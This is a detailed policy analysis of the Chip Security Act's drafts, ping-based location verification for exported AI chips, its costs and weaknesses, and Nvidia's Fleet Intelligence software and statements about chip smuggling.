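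Of the four versions, the May 2025 bill would have put the most pressure on companies to use technology in the chip. But its 180-day deadline left little time for research, so it would have favoured whatever chip designers could add through a software or firmware update. Outside developers would have struggled to produce a competing tool. The later versions allow more time but make it easier to do without such a tool. Developers deciding whether to hire engineers now have to guess what Commerce will recommend in 2027.

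Some of the bill's supporters describe something stricter than the June text. According to Faisal, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". EconoTimes reported that Scott has proposed putting tracking equipment on advanced chips to show where they are and which companies use them. An annual audit would require neither tags nor tracking equipment. If many legislators think they are voting for tracking devices, they may be disappointed with a rule that lets companies count servers, and may press Commerce for more, which could matter as much as the bill's wording.

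### Reporting a missing chip

The August 2025 draft required Commerce to make licence holders report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 amendment, the final regulation "may include" this reporting rule but does not have to.

If Commerce adopted it, the new rule would be stronger than the August draft in one respect, though it otherwise looks weaker. The August draft required a company to report what it learned, so a company that learned nothing had nothing to report. The same problem makes firms wary of tracking tools under the existing law. Under the June amendment, a company would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. This would include cases where a chip didn't respond, after a reasonable time to investigate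 or repair the fault.

Under such a rule, if it relied on pings, someone would have had to tell BIS about the Super Micro servers supposedly in storage, even without evidence of a crime. BIS would also receive reports about machines that were broken, disconnected or waiting for a building to open. It has so few officers abroad that it would need a way to sort these reports.

The optional rule is also narrower because the June trigger relates to destinations of concern, whereas the August draft covered diversion to an unauthorised user anywhere. A company in Singapore that secretly handed its chips to another tenant in the same building might not trigger the rule.

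The June amendment also authorises Commerce to keep a record of covered chips abroad, with the location and current end user of each one. This would give inspectors a current list, which they usually lack today. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, whereas the August draft let it demand this only from licence holders. Officials could then compare the accounts of a designer, a reseller and a customer, and perhaps notice when they disagreed.

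A register of this kind would create demand for databases and staff to check the entries, rather than for anything in the chip. It could still be the most useful part of the bill for enforcement. But the power is discretionary, so Commerce could leave it unused.

### Stronger mechanisms later, and no duty to require a kill switch

The first set of mechanisms must rely on techniques available at enactment, but the bill provides a second stage for considering better ones. Under the June amendment, Commerce must assess possible improvements within two years, then annually for three more. It has to consider ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, what they would cost, and whether they would slow the chip down or introduce new weaknesses. It must also estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat each method on a large scale. This is probably the most useful number in the study, because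 a method that costs $50 to defeat won't deter anyone from smuggling a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

The two versions differ on what Commerce must do after the study. Under the August 2025 draft, if Commerce identified improvements, it "shall" require them within two years, while under the June 2026 amendment it "may" require them if it considers them appropriate. If the bill is enacted at the end of 2026, the first study would be due by the end of 2028, and a requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. The market this would create for a company developing a tamper-resistant chip is therefore distant and uncertain.

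The sponsors added limits to reassure companies that the government was not seeking remote control of their products. Under the June amendment, nothing in the measure "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions or "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. Nor may the measure be construed to direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

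These clauses establish only that the Act does not *require* Commerce to demand a kill switch. They are sometimes read as prohibitions, but the sponsors could have written a simple ban if they had wanted one. Commerce would keep its other powers under the 2018 export-control law, which another clause in the same list expressly preserves. A future secretary who wanted a kill switch would have to rely on those powers and defend the decision politically.

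The hardware clause matters more for demand than the kill-switch clause does. Any early market for location checks is likely to favour software and firmware that run on chips already in production. Specialists in new secure hardware would depend on the second stage, or on customers who wanted the hardware for other reasons.

### A duty that Commerce could waive, and no money to carry it out

The June amendment includes a waiver that lets Commerce suspend any of the requirements if it determines that all three conditions are met: the requirements place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they are inconsistent with national security, and Commerce's other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips. Commerce must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

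To address the same worry, the August draft instead let Commerce waive the requirements only after trying to extend US rules to the foreign chips, using a power that covers some goods made abroad with American technology. Commerce would also have to give seven days' notice of the waiver. Both versions make a waiver awkward but not impossible. A company planning a five-year investment in verification would have to consider that Commerce might waive the requirements because of a strong Chinese competitor.

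Outsiders would also find it hard to force Commerce to write a demanding rule. The June amendment applies two provisions of the Export Control Reform Act to the new duty. One keeps companies' information confidential, and the other exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review. The amendment does require public consultation, and Congress would receive reports. But if Commerce accepted weak audits, the remedies would mostly be political, such as hearings, budget fights and letters of complaint.

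Neither the August 2025 draft nor the June 2026 amendment provides money for research or for BIS. The June text directs Commerce to "identify and support research activities", such as updating threat models, where necessary to speed up the later improvements. Commerce would also have to produce the initial report, the rule, four studies of stronger mechanisms and an annual assessment of foreign competitors. It would have to pay for all this from its ordinary budget. The increase that Congress gave BIS for 2026 might help, but it came through a separate process and Congress could reverse it.

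The bill would therefore place most of the cost of verification on companies. This would still create domestic demand, which might be larger than that from any grant programme. But companies usually look for the cheapest way to comply with a rule, and they have little reason to pay for a feature that only a future regulator or a foreign government would value.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which recounts reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, and some cybersecurity groups have also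 objected. The critics doubt the technology and worry that it would create new security weaknesses and drive foreign customers away.

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they answered the complaint about untested technology by saying that the necessary techniques already exist. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed. The bill also allows Commerce to require only what is feasible at enactment and lets it accept audits, which are not new. This is a good defence of the bill as a law that companies can obey, but it is much less helpful to anyone who hopes the bill will pay for new tools, because audits make compliance easy and require the least invention. The SIA's objection is strongest against a rule requiring pings for every exported chip, which Commerce could write but doesn't have to.

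The strength of the security objection depends largely on the mechanism. A chip that can only sign a reply to a timed message gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts a shutdown command. Even the simpler system has risks, because software that talks to an outside server can contain bugs, and someone who broke into the server might learn where a customer keeps its computers. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and built-in backdoors would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. His argument is strong against remote control but applies much less to audits or a narrow location check.

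In reply, the sponsors can point to the clauses on kill switches and cybersecurity, and to the requirement that Commerce consult security experts. But the June amendment requires a specific analysis of new vulnerabilities, and gives priority to reducing cybersecurity risk, only for the stronger mechanisms of the second stage. For the first stage, Commerce has the vaguer duty to consult widely and follow "best practices". The sponsors also changed "undermine" in the August draft to "meaningfully undermine" in the June one, so a small loss of security would no longer count. Critics would have a better case if they asked for the second-stage analysis to come first than if they treated every location check as a backdoor.

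The fear of lost sales is the hardest to assess. A foreign company might prefer a slightly worse chip that doesn't report to a server approved by Washington, and a foreign government might encourage that preference. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American calls for tracking features. A year later, as Chow reported, Beijing called the plan to put the three measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains. These reactions show that the chips' reputation can suffer before anyone has installed a tracking mechanism, though Beijing also has its own reasons to promote Chinese chips. They are weaker evidence about buyers in Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf, who may care more about getting the chips at all.

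The sponsors argue that verification could increase sales to such buyers. According to the August draft, it could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to American partners. Both drafts would require Commerce to recommend relaxations for chips with suitable mechanisms, and the August draft mentions faster licensing for chips with the later improvements. If Malaysian data centres could get licences faster by accepting pings, many customers would probably ask for pings themselves. This could be a better source of demand for the technology than the duty, because a company can meet the duty with an audit. But neither draft would require Commerce to act on its recommendations.

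## Ping-based location checks: how they work, what they cost and where they fall short

Ping-based location verification is the only one of the Chip Security Act's example checks that uses a signal from the chip. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is close to the server. The method rarely shows which building a chip is in, but it can often show that the chip is not in China, which is most of what recent versions of the bill would require.

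### From a reply time to a distance

Several proposals build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key (attestation) and sends back the result.
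3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the new number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km between server and chip:

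maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 km, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply, even over a perfectly straight cable. The reply time therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. If several landmarks time the same chip, each reply time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

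Most AI chips can't carry out this exchange alone. In a later design outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, an ordinary processor in the same server handles the connection and passes on the AI chip's signed reply. That processor must not be able to produce the signature itself, or the check would show only the processor's location. If the landmark's clock is running while the chip signs, the signing time also counts as distance, and five milliseconds of signing would add 500 km.

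The check shows roughly how far the chip is from the landmark, but not what the chip is computing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made this point in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), in response to critics who compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for a backdoor into encrypted communications. CNAS recommended the software as a way for owners to prove their chips are not in China.

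GPS can be accurate to a few metres, while IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for timing-based methods. But GPS signals are weak, and receivers often can't pick them up inside the large buildings, full of metal and electrical equipment, that house AI chips. Civilian GPS is also unencrypted and easy to fake, and researchers have faked it with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use internet addresses, Wi-Fi networks or mobile-phone masts also rely on information that the chip's owner can alter. The design outline does suggest a role for authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites at data centres near sensitive borders, if the owners agree to install antennas.

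### Why a chip can look farther away than it is

Real replies are slower than the formula predicts because cables don't run straight, network equipment queues messages, and internet companies often choose routes for commercial reasons. IAPS gives the example of a message that went from Moscow to New York via Munich and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 milliseconds could come from up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement can't rule out any location.

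Ordinary network problems can only delay a reply, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip with a poor connection.

Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real measurements between data centres. In their first case, a chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka, about 400 km away. The one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 933 km, which is more than twice the real distance but too short to reach China. In the second case, the Japanese buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, about 1,400 km from Osaka. The one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, a radius that covers all of Japan and most of China. This doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled, but the check can no longer rule it out, so someone should ask the Japanese company where the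 chip is.

A landmark can rule out China only if the maximum distance calculated from its ping is shorter than its distance from the nearest Chinese territory. A landmark in Singapore, roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, needs a reply within 20 milliseconds. A reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km from Singapore, takes at least 3 milliseconds, which leaves 17 for detours and queues. A landmark in Taipei, less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds, so it would have to be very close to the chip and have an excellent connection to it.

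For this reason, IAPS would put only a few landmarks in each region far from China and Russia, such as South America and Australia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it would need about one for each major city or small region. The design outline also recommends placing landmarks in data centres with direct links to the chip owners' internet providers, because some large companies' private networks add delays.

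Engineers can remove some of the error. In the scheme that the outline recommends, each landmark pings the chip about 20 times and uses the fastest reply, which has the least extra delay. The landmarks, whose locations are known, also time one another to calibrate how delay relates to distance in each region. The operator can then draw a tighter circle than the maximum signal speed alone would justify. But the calibration curve covers only about 95 per cent of the measurements, so perhaps one chip in 20 could be farther away than the estimate allows. The outline therefore recommends that operators compare readings over hours or days before they flag a chip.

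An operator worried about deception could instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. No signal can travel faster, but this assumption makes every circle 50% wider. After experimenting with real reply times, Brass and Aarne suspected that more than half of the chips that were where they should be might then fail the test.

Researchers have located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, according to the outline. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, so a chip could leave the country named on its licence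 unnoticed. This might not matter under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, since neither country is a destination of concern.

### The H100 prototype

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the second. Avellar and Grunewald also mention a "rudimentary" H100 prototype. Neither account names the builder, gives the distances measured or mentions any attempt to fool the system.

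The prototype is still useful evidence that the H100 can already produce the signed replies the method needs, and that the landmarks can be ordinary rented servers, at least for a demonstration. Nvidia designed the H100 before anyone in Congress proposed location checks. Intel, which runs a service that checks such signatures, lists both the H100 and the newer B200 as supported.

Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites the H100 demonstrations as evidence that the technology is already feasible. That seems right for a small system with a cooperative owner. The prototype provides little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips, many in countries with poor networks. The accuracy figures from Europe and the United States don't settle this either, because they come from general research on locating computers on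 the internet. Developers have shown that an AI chip can identify itself and that timing can locate a computer, but there is much less public evidence on how well the two methods work together at scale against an owner who is trying to cheat.

Nvidia says its own tracking tool covers more than 100,000 chips, so the claim that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" now looks too strong. That claim appeared in May 2025 in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. The article's other objection, that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it, has held up better.

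How quickly designers could deploy the method depends on whether they have to change the hardware. Some opponents of the bill's original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in the chip. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, also told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't be much work. One IAPS estimate is that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months.

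### What it would cost

Published cost estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. In their 2024 paper, Brass and Aarne estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures they called extremely tentative. At those rates, running 50 landmarks would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year after installation.

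Transformer attributes to IAPS a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 each, plus up to $1 million for the firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald give the same totals and credit them to the 2024 paper, although that paper's own figures are lower. The $1 million was originally the cost of the whole system, but in these later accounts it covers only the firmware.

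The number of landmarks needed probably depends on their purpose. A few dozen may be enough to show that a chip is not in China or Russia. Good accuracy worldwide might take more, though AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 would be enough. It is less clear why the price of each landmark rose so much. Better security and faster connections might explain some of the increase.

CSET concluded in September 2026 that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". This sounds more cautious than IAPS, probably partly because CSET has a larger system in mind. It wants landmarks, servers that collect reports, a certified operator, and inspectors who follow up leads. The IAPS figures cover little beyond firmware and landmarks. They leave out the investigators and the time customers would spend changing their firewalls, which normally block the kind of messages these checks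 rely on.

Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, is small for the organisations involved. It is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS. Spread over a million chips, it comes to $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

The low cost weakens one version of the argument that export enforcement should fund verification tools. If landmarks cost a few million dollars a year, a large foundation could fund them without help from Congress. Getting Nvidia to cooperate is a bigger obstacle than money. Outsiders seem able to make some use of the signing functions already in the H100, but the IAPS designs depend on the chip's designer to supply secure firmware and confirm which keys belong to which chips. Pressure from export enforcement could get Nvidia to do this, while a grant could not.

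BIS has come close to applying such pressure before. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS made a type of authorisation for foreign data centres conditional on applicants being able to show that chips had not left the country, and it named delay-based checks as one way to do so. The authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

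### How the method compares with inspections, video and returned chips

CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory-management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

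The table sets CSET's results beside the ratings that Avellar and Grunewald gave to similar methods.

| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | yes | high | invasive |
| Ping-based check | yes | high | not invasive |
| Mail-in inspection | no | high | relatively invasive |
| Video inspection | no | medium | relatively invasive |
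| Inventory-management tools | no | not rated | not rated |
| GPS and network-address methods | no | not rated | not rated |

The two studies disagree about mail-in inspections. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were supposed to be in Malaysia but were in Shenzhen would struggle to get them to Kuala Lumpur in time. The burden on other owners would be modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 AI chips a year.

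Avellar and Grunewald concede that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. CSET would let companies use only methods that meet every criterion, so a weakness like this can be enough to exclude a method. Avellar and Grunewald asked instead whether a method would make smuggling noticeably harder, which is possible even if some smugglers get past it.

Attestation could repair part of the weakness, even where nobody times the reply. A replica with the right sticker can't sign a challenge, so a consulate that could switch on the returned chip would have a much better test than reading its label. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using attestation in physical inspections, to confirm what the serial numbers seem to show. If inspectors at the warehouse in the Super Micro case had challenged a sample of the servers to produce a signature, the alleged dummies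 could not have done it.

Video is cheaper than a visit, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre that doesn't exist. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Inventory tools have a more basic problem, since their data usually comes from the company under inspection.

Some engineers favour a method that doesn't need landmarks. In a version that Semiconductor Engineering describes, machines in the same place keep checking that their neighbours are still there. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. The method could reveal the theft of a few servers from a working data centre, but it would be little help when a front company diverts an entire order before installing any of it.

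CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is surprising, because inspections might be expected to do better in some cases, such as when all the chips are in a few large buildings. The result depends on the model's assumptions, which nobody has checked by running a large ping system against real smugglers. BIS would also still need inspectors. A ping can show that a chip's location has not been verified, but someone usually has to visit to find out why, and CSET recommends physical inspections for that purpose.

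CSET would first let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or keep letting companies choose. This proposal is stricter than the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which would also accept signed statements from some companies that they still control their chips.

### What a timed reply leaves out

Chips in transit or storage can't reply to pings, which would have limited the method's use in the Super Micro case. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to on-site audits as the alternative for these data centres.

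A chip's history of replies can help show whether it has moved. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur has replied to a local landmark in 2 milliseconds for a year and then starts to take 40, it has probably moved, unless its owner has changed internet provider. If it stops replying, the owner can at least explain why. Investigators have much less evidence about a chip that has never replied, so a deadline for the first reply after delivery would make the system considerably more useful.

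The system would also raise false alarms. If 1 per cent of 500,000 properly located chips failed a check in a given month, BIS would have 5,000 alerts, more than three times the number of end-use checks it carries out in a year. The burden would probably be lighter than that suggests, because chips in the same building share a connection and would tend to fail together. The 5,000 alerts might come from a dozen sites, and BIS could find the cause of many of them by phone.

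A determined opponent can interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies achieves little, because it makes the chip look farther away and attracts attention. IAPS accepts that an opponent with enough money and skill could also produce misleadingly fast replies or take control of some landmarks. It suggests placing more landmarks near high-risk areas and keeping a central register of where each chip should be, so that a false location would have to match the chip's entry. The design outline adds a way of combining measurements that stays accurate even if some landmarks are compromised.

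How much this matters depends on who is trying to cheat. Brass and Aarne expect even an imperfect system to deter companies that have a lot to lose if caught. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. A smuggling ring would face extra costs and more chances to make a mistake. A government that didn't mind being caught would be a much harder opponent. That matters more for an international agreement than for most smuggling cases.

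The method also assumes that the chip's key stays secret. Petrie says Nvidia's key is built into the chip and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, take the risk more seriously and propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. They recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

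Chips that companies have already sold are another gap. TechInformed notes that Blackwell chips have stronger attestation and security controls than the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that attestation in its tool works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100 is a Hopper chip and can sign replies, so that restriction may partly reflect Nvidia's choices about security and support. But an update to support older chips would help only if owners installed it, and people who have smuggled H100s into China are unlikely to do so. The several hundred thousand chips that may already be there will mostly stay out of reach of location checks until they wear out or become obsolete.

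Finally, even an accurate location check can miss a prohibited customer, and BIS's November rule on remote access has made this gap larger than it was when IAPS proposed the method.

### Who should keep the records and run the servers

A duty to report a chip's location could easily get lost when the chip is resold. If the duty passed to each new owner, a smuggler who bought chips would be responsible for reporting where they were. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip should be and check that it is there, however often it is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

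CSET treats who should run the landmark servers as a separate question and prefers a third party certified by BIS. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD run them, with BIS periodically asking exporters or users to start a check. This would be quicker to set up because the manufacturers already control the firmware and the keys. But it would make a company responsible for checking whether its own customers, some of which might be large, had broken the law.

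Who runs the servers affects who would earn money from a legal duty to check chip locations. If Nvidia ran them, it could treat them as a small cost of selling chips, and outside developers would have little to offer. An independent operator would need staff, software and a multi-year contract, so CSET's plan would create a customer for verification services. At $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, though, the servers alone would probably support only one or two small companies. The operator would still need Nvidia's help to check the chips' signatures.

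## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software mainly helps customers monitor the AI chips in their data centres, but it can also estimate where those chips are. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, seven months after legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, and at first let customers decide whether to install it. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use it. Ordinary business reasons can explain most of what the software does. Pressure over smuggling probably explains some of Nvidia's interest in locating chips, and almost certainly explains the new requirement.

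### What the software measures

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a website that Nvidia hosts, according to a December 2025 Nvidia blog post. The customer can use the site to see how much power its chips draw, whether they are overheating, how busy they are and which ones show signs of failing. The agent can't change a chip's settings, and its source code is public, so outsiders can check what it collects.

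Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The released version also checks every day whether each chip is genuine and unaltered. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, signed with a key on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares them with expected values, and the chip passes or fails. Fleet Intelligence can also monitor the older Hopper chips, but without a signature to prove which chip is reporting.

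Neither post explains how Nvidia would locate a chip. An unnamed Nvidia official gave the best public description in a Reuters story, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The official said the software would use the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, as ping-based checks do, and would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. Nvidia confirmed that the result could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Deccan Chronicle's version of the same story, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

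These accounts don't specify whether Fleet Intelligence times the same reply that the chip signs, as the IAPS design does. If it times an ordinary message and checks the signature separately, a dishonest owner might be able to hide smuggling by answering the timed message from a server in one place while the chips are in another. The website also groups servers into "compute zones", meaning machines enrolled at the same site. The customer apparently does the enrolling, so an auditor can't treat a zone's name as a measurement of location.

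Unlike a location check, Fleet Intelligence's agent records how busy the chips are, which auditors would need to know to estimate how much computation a cloud company sold. The agent doesn't identify the company's customers or show what they computed. Nvidia mentions signatures only for the integrity check, so an owner might be able to falsify the other readings.

### Enforcement pressure and ordinary business

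The table sets the main events in Washington and Beijing beside Nvidia's statements and releases.

| Date | Governments | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Legislators introduce the Chip Security Act | Chief executive Jensen Huang says there is no evidence of diversion |
| July 2025 | The White House recommends exploring location verification; China's regulator summons Nvidia | Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors |
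| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow H200 sales to China | Nvidia confirms the location feature, which it has shown privately "in recent months" |
| March to May 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the Super Micro indictment; a House committee approves the bill | Nvidia releases Fleet Intelligence |
| November 2026 | BIS issues its remote-access rule | Nvidia announces the requirement for some foreign customers |

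The private demonstrations seem to have followed the bill by several months, which fits the idea that Congress pushed Nvidia into building the tool. But the date of the announcement is weak evidence, because Nvidia published its blog post the day after Reuters revealed the software. The date when engineers started work on the location feature would be much more useful, but Nvidia's announcements don't give it. That date may yet become public, since the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at the December 2026 hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matters under investigation (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

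Nvidia may instead have built the software because customers wanted it regardless of export controls. A company with thousands of expensive chips loses money when they overheat, fail or sit idle, and Nvidia's two posts present the product as a way to prevent this. The launch post doesn't mention smuggling. Nvidia also drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud service, so it had needed this kind of monitoring itself. It built the agent largely from tools it already had. One of these, Data Center GPU Manager, diagnoses faults on individual machines but, as TechSpot pointed out, has no central display, which the new software adds. Nvidia can benefit even though the software is free, because it plans to use fault data from many customers to predict failures.

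Google's practice is some evidence that commercial motives can be enough for location tracking too. Two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Google already tracked the AI chips in its data centres, both its own designs and others, "for security purposes" (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Google did not comment. The story was published before the Chip Security Act existed, so the bill can't have prompted the tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes the purpose as protection against theft and other security breaches, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond what Reuters reported.

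Google, however, was tracking equipment in its own buildings and would bear the loss if a chip disappeared, whereas Nvidia has already been paid for the chips its customers hold. A customer might want to track its chips for Google's reasons, but it normally knows which country its data centre is in and doesn't need Nvidia to estimate that from reply times. The estimate might help a few customers, such as a company that rents chips and has promised to keep its data in one country. Still, fleet management explains the location feature less well than it explains the power and temperature readings.

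The feature was probably also easy to add, because the agent already exchanges messages with Nvidia's servers and timing them takes little extra work. Mild political pressure could therefore have been enough to persuade Nvidia to include it, or an engineer could have thought it a sensible addition to an inventory tool.

There is much less doubt about the requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026. It applies to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said its purpose was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", and described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. No law required Nvidia to do this, but BIS had just tightened its rules, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang a week earlier, and Huang was due to appear before the Senate three days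 later.

This evidence suggests that enforcement pressure did more to spread the tool than to create it. Nvidia seems to have developed most of the technology for customers who wanted reliable data centres, then found a second use for it when politicians became angry about smuggling. That pressure still counts as domestic demand, but it is weaker than the demand needed to support the argument that export controls are a source of funding.

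### What Nvidia said about smuggling and feasibility

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Nvidia said publicly it couldn't track its products after selling them. That may have been true of its practice at the time, but it doesn't establish whether Nvidia could have built a way to track them. Bill Foster, the bill's co-sponsor and a former physicist, said then that much of the technology was already in the chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

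Huang also told reporters that month, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to a senators' letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. One reason he gave was that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could slip one into a pocket or a backpack. This was a poor argument, since smugglers can hire freight companies, and many restricted chips came in much smaller servers. Prosecutors date the $510 million of shipments in the Super Micro case to about the same weeks as his remarks, though that doesn't show that he knew about them.

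Huang denied diversion again on 20 November 2025, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in a later letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nvidia confirmed the location feature three weeks later. If Huang meant what he said, the denials support the commercial explanation for Fleet Intelligence, because a company that saw no diversion had little reason to build a tool to detect it. But the denials were also convenient for Nvidia, which was lobbying against export restrictions. In March 2026 Warren and Jim Banks asked the commerce secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who were deciding on export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

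In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the bill's requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia's trade association had publicly doubted the same requirements in March.

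This account comes only from Foster, who has promoted the bill from the start. He said the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. It is also unclear what the representatives were agreeing to. They may have been thinking of inspections, which the bill would also accept and any large company can arrange. The admission would be far more significant if they meant that Nvidia could reliably locate every exported chip.

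The account is still believable because Nvidia's actions support it. Nvidia confirmed in 2025 that its software could indicate which country a chip was in, and it had released that software by the time of the interview. Foster's story therefore adds less to the debate over feasibility than it might seem to. It would be more damaging if the conversations took place before Nvidia told the public about the feature, but the summary of the interview doesn't say when they happened.

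Huang's position had changed considerably by the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), the admission of smuggling that Mollman quoted was Huang's first.

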